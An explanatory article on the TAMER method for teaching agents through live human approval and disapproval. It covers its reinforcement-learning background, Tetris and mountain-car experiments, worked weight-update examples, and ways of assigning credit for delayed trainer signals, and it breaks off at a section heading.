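# TAMER: learning a model of human reward and acting greedily on it

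## The problem of teaching an agent by live approval and disapproval

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a method for teaching a computer program, the "agent", a task by signalling whether it is doing well as it acts. Knox and Stone introduced the method at the University of Texas at Austin in *TAMER* (2008) and first tested it on Tetris. A human trainer watches the agent place falling pieces on a board and can press one key for good and another for bad. The agent turns each key press into a positive or negative number and attaches it to the placement the trainer was judging. From these pairs it fits a model that predicts the number the trainer would give to any placement on any board. When the next piece appears, the agent runs every legal placement through the model and takes the one with the highest prediction. It does not work out where that placement will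 lead later in the game or receive the game's score.

### Some terms from reinforcement learning

TAMER uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numeric signal. A *state* is the situation the agent faces at one moment (in Tetris, the board and the piece about to land). An *action* is a choice available in that state, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. After an action, the agent receives a number called the *reward*. Usually a programmer writes the function that computes it, for instance one point per cleared line, and this kind of reward is called *environmental reward*. The states, the actions, the rules by which actions change the state, and the reward function are the main parts of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal description of a task that takes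 a series of decisions.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, in which a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies each reward once per step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose one action brings a reward of 2 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another brings only a reward of 10 two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 2 and the second is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent should choose the second. With γ = 0.4, the second is worth only 1.6, so the agent should choose the first. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called *myopic*. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

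Action values are hard to learn because reward often arrives long after the decisions that earned it. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of checkers, where the reward is zero until the game ends and the algorithm has to work out which moves deserve credit or blame. Agents that start with no knowledge of the task often need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of trials to perform satisfactorily. That is tolerable in a simulator, but a robotic car cannot make a thousand attempts at learning to drive on mountain roads.

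TAMER replaces most of this with regression, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. Each example pairs a list of measurements with a number, called the label, and the procedure adjusts the function until its outputs come close to the labels. In Tetris, the measurements describe how a placement changes the board (the heights of the columns, the number of covered holes), and the label is the trainer's signal. If the trainer keeps giving −1 to placements that bury a hole, the function will predict a low number for the next such placement, even on a board that has never come up before.

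### The interactive shaping problem

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) define the problem separately from their solution. An agent receives a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action in each. A person who understands a predefined performance measure watches and occasionally sends a positive or negative number (h₁, h₂, …) that correlates with their assessment of what the agent has just done. The problem is how the agent can learn the best possible policy, as judged by the performance measure, from this information alone. Knox and Stone called the signals "reinforcement" in 2009 and later settled on *human reward*.

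The agent has to do well on a measure that it cannot read, so whatever quantity it maximizes is a stand-in for what the trainer wants. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore separate the learning objective, which a designer builds into the agent, from the task objective, which only the trainer knows. They warn that an agent can maximize the learning objective and still do the task badly. Knox's 2012 doctoral dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, defines a solution as a mapping from human reward to an objective such that maximizing the objective generally produces the behaviour the trainer wants. The broad goal is an agent that people can train to do anything, but according to *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, the researchers keep to tasks with a predefined performance measure so that they can tell how well an algorithm works.

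Knox and Stone remove the reward function R from the MDP, leaving what they call an MDP\R, so that the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour. In an MDP, the reward function and the rest of the specification already determine which policies are optimal. If R stayed, a trainer who wanted the Tetris agent to build a tower on the left would be working against a function that rewards cleared lines. Knox and Stone had given more practical reasons a year earlier. Some tasks are hard to write down as a reward function, such as driving, where the driver has to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and keep up speed all at once. They also pointed out that where an agent serves people, the correct policy sometimes depends on the particular person's preferences. Experimenters can still count cleared lines to score the agent, as long as the agent does not learn from the count.

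The word "shaping" has two meanings. In animal learning, where B. F. Skinner developed the idea, it means rewarding successive approximations of a target behaviour. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a trainer teaching a dog to jump and touch a circle on a wall first rewards it for approaching the wall, then only for touching the wall, then only for touching it higher up. In reinforcement learning, the word more often means adding bonus terms to the coded reward, so that the agent receives one combined signal. TAMER is shaping only in the animal trainer's sense. The first two papers are confusing because they use the word in different senses. In 2008 Knox and Stone wrote that TAMER "does not rely on shaping", meaning bonus terms, but in 2009 they presented the same framework as a way to shape agents.

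Knox and colleagues also defend keeping human and environmental reward separate as a design choice. A trainer's signal can judge an action directly, while credit for environmental reward still has to be traced back through the history of the task, so a sum of the two would no longer be a direct judgment of the action. Adding them would also require someone to decide how many cleared lines in Tetris a trainer's key press is worth, and to make a similar decision for each task and probably for each trainer. Knox and colleagues offered this argument as a conjecture, without an experiment. It applies more to simply adding the two signals than to using both, and Knox's dissertation reports two techniques for learning from both that consistently did better than learning from either alone.

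### Earlier agents that people trained

Before TAMER, people had already trained artificial agents with praise and blame. Some of this work copied clicker training, in which an animal trainer pairs the sound of a clicker with a treat until the click works as a reward by itself, then uses clicks to mark the right behaviour. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) used the technique to teach an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, unusual behaviours and sequences of actions. A European patent on the technique, *autonomous robot* (2006), gives digging as its example. The trainer leads the robot from "sit" through "hello" to "dig", clicking repeatedly along the way as a secondary reinforcer, and gives the primary reinforcer once the robot digs. Another group trained a simulated dog, which learned sequences of several actions and linked them to spoken cues. Knox and Stone object that neither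 dog project measured performance with an explicit metric, so it is unclear whether the methods would work on more complex tasks.

Cobot, a software agent in the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO, produced much more data. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how it chose every few minutes among nine actions, such as starting a topic of conversation, introducing two users to each other or keeping quiet. Users could give it a "reward" or "punish" command at any time, and it also counted a hug as weak approval and a spank as weak disapproval. Cobot credited each signal to its most recent chosen action, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then passed part of the credit back to earlier ones. Over five months it took 63,123 such actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, from 254 users. Most users soon lost interest (218 gave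 feedback 20 times or fewer), and for most the learned policy stayed close to random. For the most active user, who gave feedback on 594 actions and liked a word game called a roll call, Cobot learned to choose roll calls with probability 0.99.

The average reward that Cobot received nevertheless fell as it learned. Isbell and colleagues attributed this to users' tastes drifting as the novelty wore off and to satisfied users no longer bothering to send signals. This is a problem for any algorithm that tries to accumulate human reward, because an agent that has learned exactly what its trainer likes may receive less reward than one that still performs badly. Knox and colleagues cite the Cobot result as evidence that human reward is a "moving target", which seems right. They also conjecture that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but the Cobot data are weak support for this,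 since silence from contented users would produce the same decline.

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built the third predecessor, an agent in a virtual kitchen. It used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and stored the estimates in a table. Its reward at each step was the sum of human and environmental reward. Trainers could attach a signal to a particular object, and 15 of 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that the agent was facing but had never handled. According to Knox and colleagues, this and interviews led Thomaz and Breazeal to conclude that many people were rewarding what the agent was about to do. TAMER applies all signals, including these, to past behaviour.

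Cobot and the kitchen agent both fed human signals into ordinary reinforcement learning, as if a person were one more coded reward function. TAMER departs from this in how it treats the signal's timing, what it learns from it and how far ahead it looks. Because people take time to react, TAMER assumes a probability distribution over the delay and uses it to spread each signal over the recent actions that the trainer may have been judging. It fits an explicit predictor of human reward, written Ĥ(s, a), which the agent can go on using after the trainer has left. And it sets γ to 0. (Other projects that learn from human reward also use lower values of γ than is usual with coded reward, though not 0.)

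The case for γ = 0 assumes that trainers already consider long-term consequences when they judge a move. Someone watching a game of checkers may mark a move as bad because they can see that it will lose the game ten moves later, even though no piece has been captured yet. Their signal is then more like a noisy, slightly late action value than a reward, so the agent has no need to add up future signals. If trainers do not judge in this way, the argument fails. In 2009 Knox and colleagues listed this assumption as a conjecture and offered the good results on Tetris as support.

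### Why ask for evaluation instead of demonstration or advice?

A person can also teach an agent by demonstration, controlling it while it records what to do in each state, or by giving advice of the form "if this condition holds, take that action". Knox and Stone expected an ideal agent to combine several of these methods, but argued that evaluation requires the least from the teacher. A robot may have more joints than a person can control at once, and flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert, but many more people can see whether the flight is going well. Advice-taking systems of the time needed either a scripting language or a language interface built from hand-labelled samples. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, but trainers still often know that something went wrong without knowing why, and then they have no advice to give.

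Knox and Stone tested only part of what they argued. They expected shaping to have four benefits: agents would need fewer trials, nobody would have to code an evaluation function, lay users could teach the policies they prefer, and agents could learn in domains too complex for them to learn alone. Their experiments addressed the first three. Nine people trained Tetris agents, and nineteen trained agents on mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. But the experimenters told everyone to aim for the highest environmental reward, so the results are evidence about whether lay users can teach a given task, and provide little evidence about whether they can teach behaviour of their own choosing. The experiments also compared the trained agents with agents that learned alone, not with agents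 taught by demonstration or advice.

Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011), in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, ran a pilot study comparing feedback with demonstration. Sixteen undergraduates taught agents by both methods on mountain car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Demonstration did better on both tasks, both during teaching and in later tests of the learned policies. The size of the gap is unreliable, however. A simulated coin toss decided which method each student used first, and on cart pole it put feedback first for 14 of the 16. Among students who used a given method second, the two methods did almost equally well. The experimenters also changed the spoken instructions after eleven students. Feedback had worked noticeably better on mountain car in the 2009 experiment, where the trainers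 were better prepared.

Before the pilot, Knox and colleagues expected that giving feedback would require less knowledge of the task than demonstrating it. Afterward, they suspected that people who know little about a task discover a good strategy more easily by taking the controls, and they recommended that trainers first perform a new task themselves or watch someone do it competently. They did not measure mental effort, which feedback was also supposed to reduce. In 2014, Knox and Stone still introduced both advantages, less expertise and a lower cognitive load, with the words "we speculate".

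## How a TAMER agent learns from signals and chooses actions

In Tetris, pieces land more than a second apart, so the trainer can judge each placement separately and every signal plainly belongs to one action. (Faster tasks need a way to divide a signal among several recent actions.) For slow tasks like this, the algorithm that Knox and Stone published in 2009 takes fifteen lines of pseudocode. The agent starts with an untrained model and then repeats a loop, once per time step:

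1. Read h, the human reward that has arrived since the previous time step.
2. If h is not zero, compute the error h − Ĥ(s, a), where s and a are the state and action that the trainer was judging.
3. Adjust the model so that its prediction for that action moves towards h.
4. Observe the new state and compute Ĥ for every legal action in it.
5. Take the action with the highest prediction, store its description for the next update and wait for the next time step.

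When h is zero, the agent skips the update, since the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped training because the agent already plays well enough.

Trainers could press a key several times to make a signal stronger. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues capped the strength, so h was a whole number from −4 to 4. The instructions told trainers to wait until a placement was complete and judge it while the next piece was falling. By then the agent has already chosen where that piece will go. As Knox and Stone noted in 2008, the agent can therefore repeat a bad move once before the first negative signal about it takes effect.

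### A worked example with two features

The framework leaves the choice of model open. For Tetris, Knox and Stone used a linear model, which multiplies each measurement of a placement by a weight and adds up the results. After a signal, each weight changes by

step size × error × value of that measurement.

The agent adjusts its model's weights by gradient descent, a standard way to reduce prediction error in small steps. The step size, α, sets how far a single signal can move the weights.

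Suppose the model uses only two measurements: the change in the number of holes (empty cells with a filled cell somewhere above them) and the change in the height of the tallest column. The step size is 0.1 and both weights start at zero. The model therefore predicts a reward of zero for every placement, so the agent breaks the tie by choosing its first placement at random. Say that this placement adds one hole and two rows of height, and that the trainer sends −1. The error is −1 − 0 = −1. The weight on holes becomes 0.1 × −1 × 1 = −0.1, and the weight on height becomes 0.1 × −1 × 2 = −0.2.

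The next piece can go in two places. One adds no holes and one row of height, (0, 1), with a prediction of −0.2. The other adds one hole and one row, (1, 1), with a prediction of −0.3. The agent chooses the first, and the trainer sends +1, so the error is 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2. The weight on height rises by 0.12 to −0.08, while the weight on holes stays at −0.1 because this placement did not change the number of holes.

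| Placement (holes, height) | Prediction after the −1 | Prediction after the +1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.5 | −0.26 |
| (1, 1) | −0.3 | −0.18 |
| (0, 1) | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| (1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (0, −1) | +0.2 | +0.08 |

The trainer has never judged the placements in the last two rows. After the first signal, the model predicted more reward for adding a hole but no height, (1, 0), than for adding height but no hole, (0, 1), which is a poor way to play Tetris. The second signal reversed that order. The model also gives its highest prediction to (0, −1), a placement that lowers the stack, as happens when it completes a row. The trainer has not yet rewarded a completed row, but the negative weight on height already makes the agent favour one. After two signals, the model can make a rough prediction for every possible placement, and this generalization is how TAMER can learn from so few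 signals.

### Describing an action by what it changes

The numbers in the example are changes to the board, the only description of an action that Knox and Stone used in 2008. The agent measures the board, works out how it would look after a given placement, measures that resulting board and subtracts the first measurements from the second. The name of the action ("rotate once, drop in column four") is not an input to the model. Pieces of different shapes have different legal placements, so a model that used names would have to learn about each named placement separately. *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework* (Knox and Stone, 2009) lists the 21 measurements used in its experiments: the heights of the ten columns, the nine height differences between neighbouring columns, the maximum column height and the number of holes.

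With a linear model, the subtraction does not affect which placement ranks highest, because every candidate starts from the same board and so has the same amount subtracted from its score. It does affect what the model learns. Suppose a trainer sends +1 for a clever placement on a board that already has twelve holes. If the model used the raw count, the update would multiply the error by twelve and increase the weight on holes, as if the trainer had praised them. If the model uses the change in the count instead, the twelve existing holes do not affect the update.

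This may partly explain a result that Knox and colleagues report without details: when they modelled human reward as a function of the state alone, the agent learned nothing appreciable. Their own explanation is the trainer's workload. To teach a policy through a model of states, the trainer has to get the model to rank all the states correctly, which is hard even when there are few of them. With a model of states and actions, the trainer only has to get it to rank the best action first in each state.

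To compute the changes, the agent has to predict what its action will do. It uses this prediction only to describe the action. In Tetris it can predict the effect of its own placement exactly, but the game then draws the next piece at random. Knox and Stone therefore measure the board after the piece has landed and any full rows have disappeared, but before the next piece appears. Reinforcement learning researchers call this state an *afterstate*. If the action's own effect is uncertain, Knox and Stone suggest averaging the measurements over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent doesn't know the effects of its actions, it can learn to predict them, and they expect small errors to do little harm because the agent looks only one step ahead.

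### Why the order of the predictions is enough

After the +1 in the worked example, the model still predicts −0.08 for the placement that the trainer has just approved. As an estimate of what the trainer will send next time, this is bad. For choosing an action it does no harm, because the agent only compares predictions within one state and takes the largest. Knox and Stone state the requirement as

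Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) if and only if H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂),

where H is the trainer's actual reward function. If this holds for every state and every pair of actions, acting greedily on Ĥ and acting greedily on H produce the same policy. Strictly, the condition asks for more than the agent needs, since a mix-up between the third-best and fourth-best placements never affects what it does.

The condition matters because TAMER has few signals to learn from. Training lasts minutes, and with small steps the predictions stay too close to zero to match the trainer's actual reward values. Knox and Stone therefore aim only to get the predictions in the right order. Nobody can directly check that order because H exists only in the trainer's head. They call measuring against H "impractical to impossible" and score their agents by environmental reward instead.

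There is also probably no single H to recover. Knox and colleagues observed that trainers usually accept any of several policies that seem good enough, rather than having one in mind. This set may grow when a trainer gets bored, or shrink when the agent does better than expected.

### Exploring without random moves

A fully greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, could easily get stuck because it never finds out about the alternatives. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents avoid this by making some moves at random. The designer of a TAMER agent can choose how it selects actions, but according to Knox, Glass and colleagues, all TAMER agents up to the time of their study were fully greedy. The trainer's disapproval, rather than random moves, leads these agents to try other actions. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted reward falls until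 another action has a higher one, and the agent tries that action.

In the worked example, the agent with weights (−0.1, −0.08) narrowly ranks (0, 1) above (1, 0). If it takes (0, 1) again and the trainer sends −1, the error is −0.92 and the weight on height falls to −0.172. Because the two predictions were close, this single signal is enough to make the agent rank (1, 0) first and take it at the next opportunity.

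Because the weights are shared and both placements add one row of height, punishing (0, 1) also lowers the prediction for (1, 1) by the same amount. The agent will therefore never switch to (1, 1), however often the trainer punishes (0, 1). To get (1, 1), the trainer would first have to change the weight on holes by rewarding a placement that adds a hole when the agent happens to make one.

The trainers' instructions, which Knox and Stone published with the 2009 paper, suggest punishing more often and rewarding less often when the Tetris player is not doing something the trainer wants, then rewarding the action heavily once it appears. So the finding that greedy selection explores enough comes from trainers who had advice on how to make the agent explore.

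Knox and Stone say the method fails mainly when the trainer is unaware of an action or does not know how good it is, and so will not punish the agent for neglecting it. A similar failure occurs when the trainer knows of something better but is content with what the agent does now. If an action keeps earning praise, its predicted reward stays the highest, and the agent never tries anything else in that situation. The experimenters worried about this on mountain car. In their instructions to AI students and postdocs, they warned that one of the biggest dangers to the results was that trainers might consider an agent "good enough" when it could be much better. These trainers first had to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal strategy.

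Deliberately choosing worse actions can also draw more feedback from a trainer. In one experiment in *How humans teach agents*, the agent chose actions with lower predicted reward when its trainer had been sending fewer signals. Trainers responded by giving feedback more often, which gave the agent more examples to learn from. It was unclear whether the agents ended up playing better.

### When the trainer's standards move

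The description so far assumes that H is fixed, but H will change during training if trainers raise their standards, as Knox and colleagues conjectured they do. They reasoned that people reward improvement more than absolute quality. A teacher praises a child for learning long division but not a high-school senior for knowing it. If trainers treat agents the same way, a placement that earned +1 in the first game may earn nothing or −1 in the third, and the early examples become misleading.

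Knox and Stone concluded that the learning algorithm should update after each signal and should give recent signals more weight. Gradient descent with a constant step size does both. In the simplest case, with one measurement that always equals 1, each signal replaces the old prediction with

(1 − α) × old prediction + α × h.

The influence of a signal is therefore multiplied by 1 − α each time a new one arrives. With α = 0.1, a signal from ten signals ago counts about 35% as much as the latest one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With α = 0.01, it counts about 90% as much. A plain average would weight all signals equally. Larger measurements make old signals fade faster, because the effective step is α times the sum of the squared measurements. In the worked example this was 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5, which is why a single signal of −1 moved the prediction for (1, 2) halfway from 0 to −1.

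Knox and Stone had not yet tested the conjecture about rising standards in 2009, but MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues later did in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two walks the dog behaved accordingly. On the third walk, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third walk, the average rating was +9.8 among participants who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen an alright dog, and −10.8 among those who had seen a good dog.

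This is much better evidence than the falling reward that Cobot received, because participants had to respond to every step, so silence cannot explain the difference. But the dog followed a script and the experimenters had announced its skill in advance, so the experiment did not track anyone's standards as they rose over a real training session. It does show that people judge the same step differently depending on how the learner usually behaves. This suggests that human reward depends on the agent's current policy as well as on the state and action, so the H that TAMER tries to learn, which depends only on state and action, cannot fully describe it.

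Favouring recent signals lets the model follow such changes, but it can also make the agent unlearn a correct action when the trainer rewards it weakly. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They trained it to stay with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, and then trained it to drive forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. They rewarded this once, more weakly than before, and the robot drove forward. The model had been predicting a large reward for staying, so the small one pulled that prediction below the one for driving forward. MacGlashan and colleagues set up the case to show a weakness that their own algorithm does not share, but the same calculation applies to any TAMER agent that treats the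 size of a signal as a label.

A smaller step size would make such accidents rarer, but the agent would also be slower to follow a trainer who really has changed their mind. The same trade-off arises wherever the reward changes during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) still describes the relationship between a learner's rate of adaptation and its stability as unresolved.

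### Turning a reinforcement learning agent into a TAMER agent

Much of TAMER's code already exists in ordinary reinforcement learning programs. Knox and Stone give a recipe for converting Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values. In its simplest form, with a linear model, Sarsa changes each weight after every step by

α × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] × the measurement's value,

where r is the environmental reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The middle term passes value back from later states to earlier ones. If γ is 0 this term disappears, and putting h in the place of r leaves α × [h − Q(s, a)] × the measurement's value. This is TAMER's update, with Q in the role of Ĥ. Q-learning differs from Sarsa only in that it uses the value of the best next action in the middle term, so the same change turns it into the same algorithm. The full recipe has six steps:

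| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Set γ to 0 | Predictions about later states drop out of the update |
| Make action selection greedy | The agent stops making random moves |
| Replace r with h | The trainer's signal becomes the label |
| Skip the update when h = 0 | Silence leaves the model unchanged |
| Set λ to 0 | Each signal adjusts the prediction for one action only |
| Consider a step size of 0.01 or less | Each signal moves the weights less |

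The parameter λ controls how strongly a reward also adjusts the estimates for earlier actions. Because of the fourth step, a TAMER agent does not learn from a reward of zero, as a reinforcement learning agent would. If it did, every action without a response would pull its prediction towards zero, and the agent would slowly forget what it had learned once the trainer had left.

The method applies when time steps are at least a second apart and the trainer can see what the agent is doing. Knox and Stone advise using measurements with roughly similar ranges, since otherwise a few large ones dominate the small number of updates. They also recommend a model that generalizes broadly to unseen situations, and say that trainers give better feedback when the agent can show its action or intention than when they see only the result.

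They also recommend starting with an agent that already learns the task well, because someone has already tuned its model. The trainer therefore needs no technical knowledge, but an expert has usually chosen which features of the task the agent can detect.

### When the model cannot express the trainer's judgement

Knox and Stone wrote that a trainer could teach "any behavior that its model can represent". That restriction is serious for a linear model built on changes. Such a model makes the same prediction for (0, 1) on a nearly empty board as on a nearly full one, where one more row may end the game. A trainer who tolerates the placement early and punishes it late is consistent, but the model can only fit the difference as noise. Its prediction will end up somewhere between the two judgements or close to the most recent one.

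For a public demonstration in 2009, Knox and Stone added two measurements of the depth of wells (narrow gaps with filled cells on both sides), bringing the total to 23, and then added the square of each, for 46 in all. The squares let the model take the current board into account. Raising the tallest column from 2 rows to 3 increases its square by 5, while raising it from 15 to 16 increases it by 31, so a negative weight on the square penalizes the extra row about six times as much on the taller stack. Knox and Stone report that these additions raised the average number of lines a good trainer's agent cleared per game by a factor of five to ten. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. If it is even roughly right, the choice of measurements had limited the agents more than the quality of the feedback had.

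A model can also fail to learn the right order even when it can express it, because the update fits the size of the trainer's signals, not their order. Suppose a model's only measurement is the change in height, and the trainer wants a tall tower. The trainer sends −4 for a placement that adds one row and −1 for a placement that adds two, since two is better but still too few. Any positive weight would put these in the right order. But the weight that best fits the two signals is −1.2, which predicts −1.2 for one row and −2.4 for two, so the agent chooses the placement that the trainer likes less. If the trainer had sent +4 for the two-row placement, the best weight would have been 0.8 and the order would have been right. The advice to reward a wanted action heavily therefore helps the model learn the right order, as well as helping with exploration.

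Knox and Stone suspected something of this kind in 2008, when their Tetris agents learned quickly but levelled off far below the best programs, some of which used the same kind of model. They suggested that the measurements might be good enough to describe an excellent policy but not a trainer's reward function. They thought a more likely cause was the use of incremental updates with a constant step size, which also lets the agent adapt as the trainer's feedback changes. They did not run an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. More flexible models, such as the neural networks of later versions, can represent more of a trainer's judgement but have more weights to set from the same few signals.

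## Matching a delayed signal to the behaviour it judged

In the mountain car task, the agent chooses about every 150 milliseconds whether to accelerate left, accelerate right or not accelerate. If a trainer sees the car accelerate the wrong way and presses the punishment key 0.4 seconds later, the car has completed about two more actions by then. The Tetris procedure attaches each signal only to the latest action that the trainer could have judged, so here it could punish the car for correcting its mistake. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which assumed that feedback arrives after a random delay, found that feedback could harm learning if the agent treated it as immediate.

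Knox and Stone did not study exactly how fast is too fast, but from experience they judged that a trainer can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, and cannot when there are several per second. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), they put the boundary at roughly one action per second. A simulator can run more slowly, but that may change the character of the task, and a real helicopter can't be slowed down. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another option, an algorithm that pauses at every step to give the user time to respond, although at mountain car's pace that would mean a hundred pauses in fifteen seconds of driving.

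Matching a trainer's signal to the behaviour it judged is a much smaller problem than credit assignment in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward at the end of a game of checkers might be due to any earlier move. The trainer's signal is delayed only by the time it takes to judge the behaviour and press a key, however long the task lasts. The agent therefore only has to work out which of its last few actions the trainer was judging, and it can do this mostly from their timing. This depends on the trainer being able to judge behaviour promptly. Knox and Stone left open how TAMER should change for tasks in which the behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late.

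### From a delay to a share of the credit

Knox and Stone start by assuming that each signal judges exactly one action. They admit that this "will undoubtedly be wrong at times", but expect little harm because their rule spreads the signal over neighbouring actions. They also treat an action as lasting until the agent's next choice, because the trainer sees its effect on the screen for that long.

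Next, the designer chooses a delay density f, a probability distribution over the time between an action and the signal that judges it. Suppose a signal arrives now, and some earlier action began b seconds ago and ended e seconds ago. If the signal was judging that action, the delay must lie between e and b. The probability of this is the area under the density between those two points, and Knox and Stone call it the action's *credit*:

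credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = b.

Each action begins when the previous one ends, so the intervals cover the recent past without gaps or overlaps. The credits therefore add up to the whole area under f, which is 1, except that just after the start of a session some of that area may fall before the first action. The agent only needs to remember actions whose credit is not close to zero.

For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay occurred. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that window, and an action's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds for which it overlaps the window. If a signal arrives exactly at the boundary between two steps, the five latest steps get these credits:

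| Step | Seconds before the signal | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3rd latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 4th latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 5th latest | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A signal that arrived 50 milliseconds into a step would produce a slightly different division. The 2009 algorithm, as written, ignores this difference. It reads the clock and collects signals once per step, so it treats a signal sent mid-step as if it had arrived at the next boundary.

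The rule also ignores what the actions were. If the car made one glaring mistake among several ordinary moves, the trainer was probably reacting to the mistake, but the rule still assigns credit by timing alone.

### How fast can a trainer respond?

In 2009, Knox and Stone gave zero probability to delays shorter than 0.2 seconds, assuming that trainers cannot respond faster. In support, they reproduced histograms from a 1984 study by William Hockley, in which people searched a visual display or their memory for an item. The histograms show how long one participant took to correctly answer "no" for sets of three, four and five items, on a time axis from 200 to 1,600 milliseconds.

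This reasonably supports the minimum, since judging whether a car is driving well is unlikely to be faster than looking for an item among three. However, Knox and Stone later used a minimum of 0.15 seconds for another task. The study gives no support for the maximum of 0.6 seconds. In the reproduced passage, Hockley reports that a larger set delayed all responses in the visual task but mainly lengthened the tail of slow responses in the memory task. The delay therefore depends on how hard the judgement is, so a density that suits one task may not suit another.

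Even the minimum fails if the trainer gives feedback on behaviour that hasn't happened yet, as many trainers of the kitchen agent seem to have done. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of feedback such as brain signals, describes assigning credit to future behaviour as relatively unexplored.

### Three ways of using the credits

The agent then has to turn the credits into training examples. Researchers have done this in three ways, and the agent can learn quite different things from the same key press depending on which one is used.

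Suppose the trainer sends +1 and the credits are those in the table. The car was accelerating right during the step with credit 0.25 and left during the two steps with credit 0.375 each. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the model doesn't use the car's position or speed and has one weight per action, equal to the predicted reward for that action.

**Blending the measurements.** The 2009 algorithm makes a single update for the whole group of actions. It multiplies the measurements of each step by the step's credit, adds them up and treats the result as if it described one action:

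error = h − prediction for the blend.

In the example, the blend is 0.25 "right" and 0.75 "left". With a step size of 0.1 and both weights at zero, the error is 1, so the weight for right rises by 0.025 and the weight for left by 0.075. If the same actions and signal kept recurring, the weights would settle at 0.4 and 1.2, because 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1. The update fits only the credit-weighted average of the predictions to the signal, and the weight for left ends up higher because left made up more of the blend.

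This works well with a linear model, because its prediction for a weighted average of measurements equals the same weighted average of its predictions for the individual measurements. It would make less sense with a neural network that takes images as input, because an average of several screenshots shows a situation that never occurred.

**Sharing out the signal.** The version of TAMER in Knox's dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, gives each action its own label, made up of its shares of all the signals that might refer to it:

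label = sum over signals of (credit × h).

Knox and Stone give the procedure in their pseudocode for VI-TAMER, an agent that learns TAMER's reward model but plans ahead with it. Every new action starts with a label of 0. When a signal arrives, the agent adds each recent action's share of it to that action's label. Once an action is too old to receive more credit, the agent passes the finished training example to the model. In the mountain-car case, the labels are 0.25 for the step to the right and 0.375 for each of the two steps to the left. With repetition, the model would learn these values.

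Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, write that their earlier method created a separate example for every recent step each time a signal arrived, whereas the revised method creates one example per step. Their description of the earlier method does not quite match the single blended update in the 2009 pseudocode. The change matters when signals come close together. Suppose two presses each assign a share of 0.375 to the same step. A model fitted to two separate examples would predict 0.375, whereas adding the shares first gives one example labelled 0.75. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used this summing method, which they called "delay-weighted aggregate reward", to train a wheeled robot called Nexi.

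**Weighting the errors.** Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network that learns from screen images, and used the credits differently. They pair each signal with every action it might refer to, and measure the model's error on each pair as

loss = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]².

The weight w is the same integral of the delay density as before, but h is not divided. In the example, all three steps have a target of 1, though a step with less credit has less influence on the model. With enough repetition, the predictions for left and right would both reach 1.

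| Method | Prediction for right | Prediction for left |
|---|---|---|
| Blending the measurements | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Sharing out the signal | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Weighting the errors | 1 | 1 |

These are the values after many repetitions. After one small update, all three methods would have moved the left weight about three times as far as the right. Their results diverge as the predictions approach their targets. With weighted errors, the model can learn to prefer left only if right also occurs near lower signals, for example when the trainer punishes it on another occasion.

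### What happens when the trainer presses repeatedly

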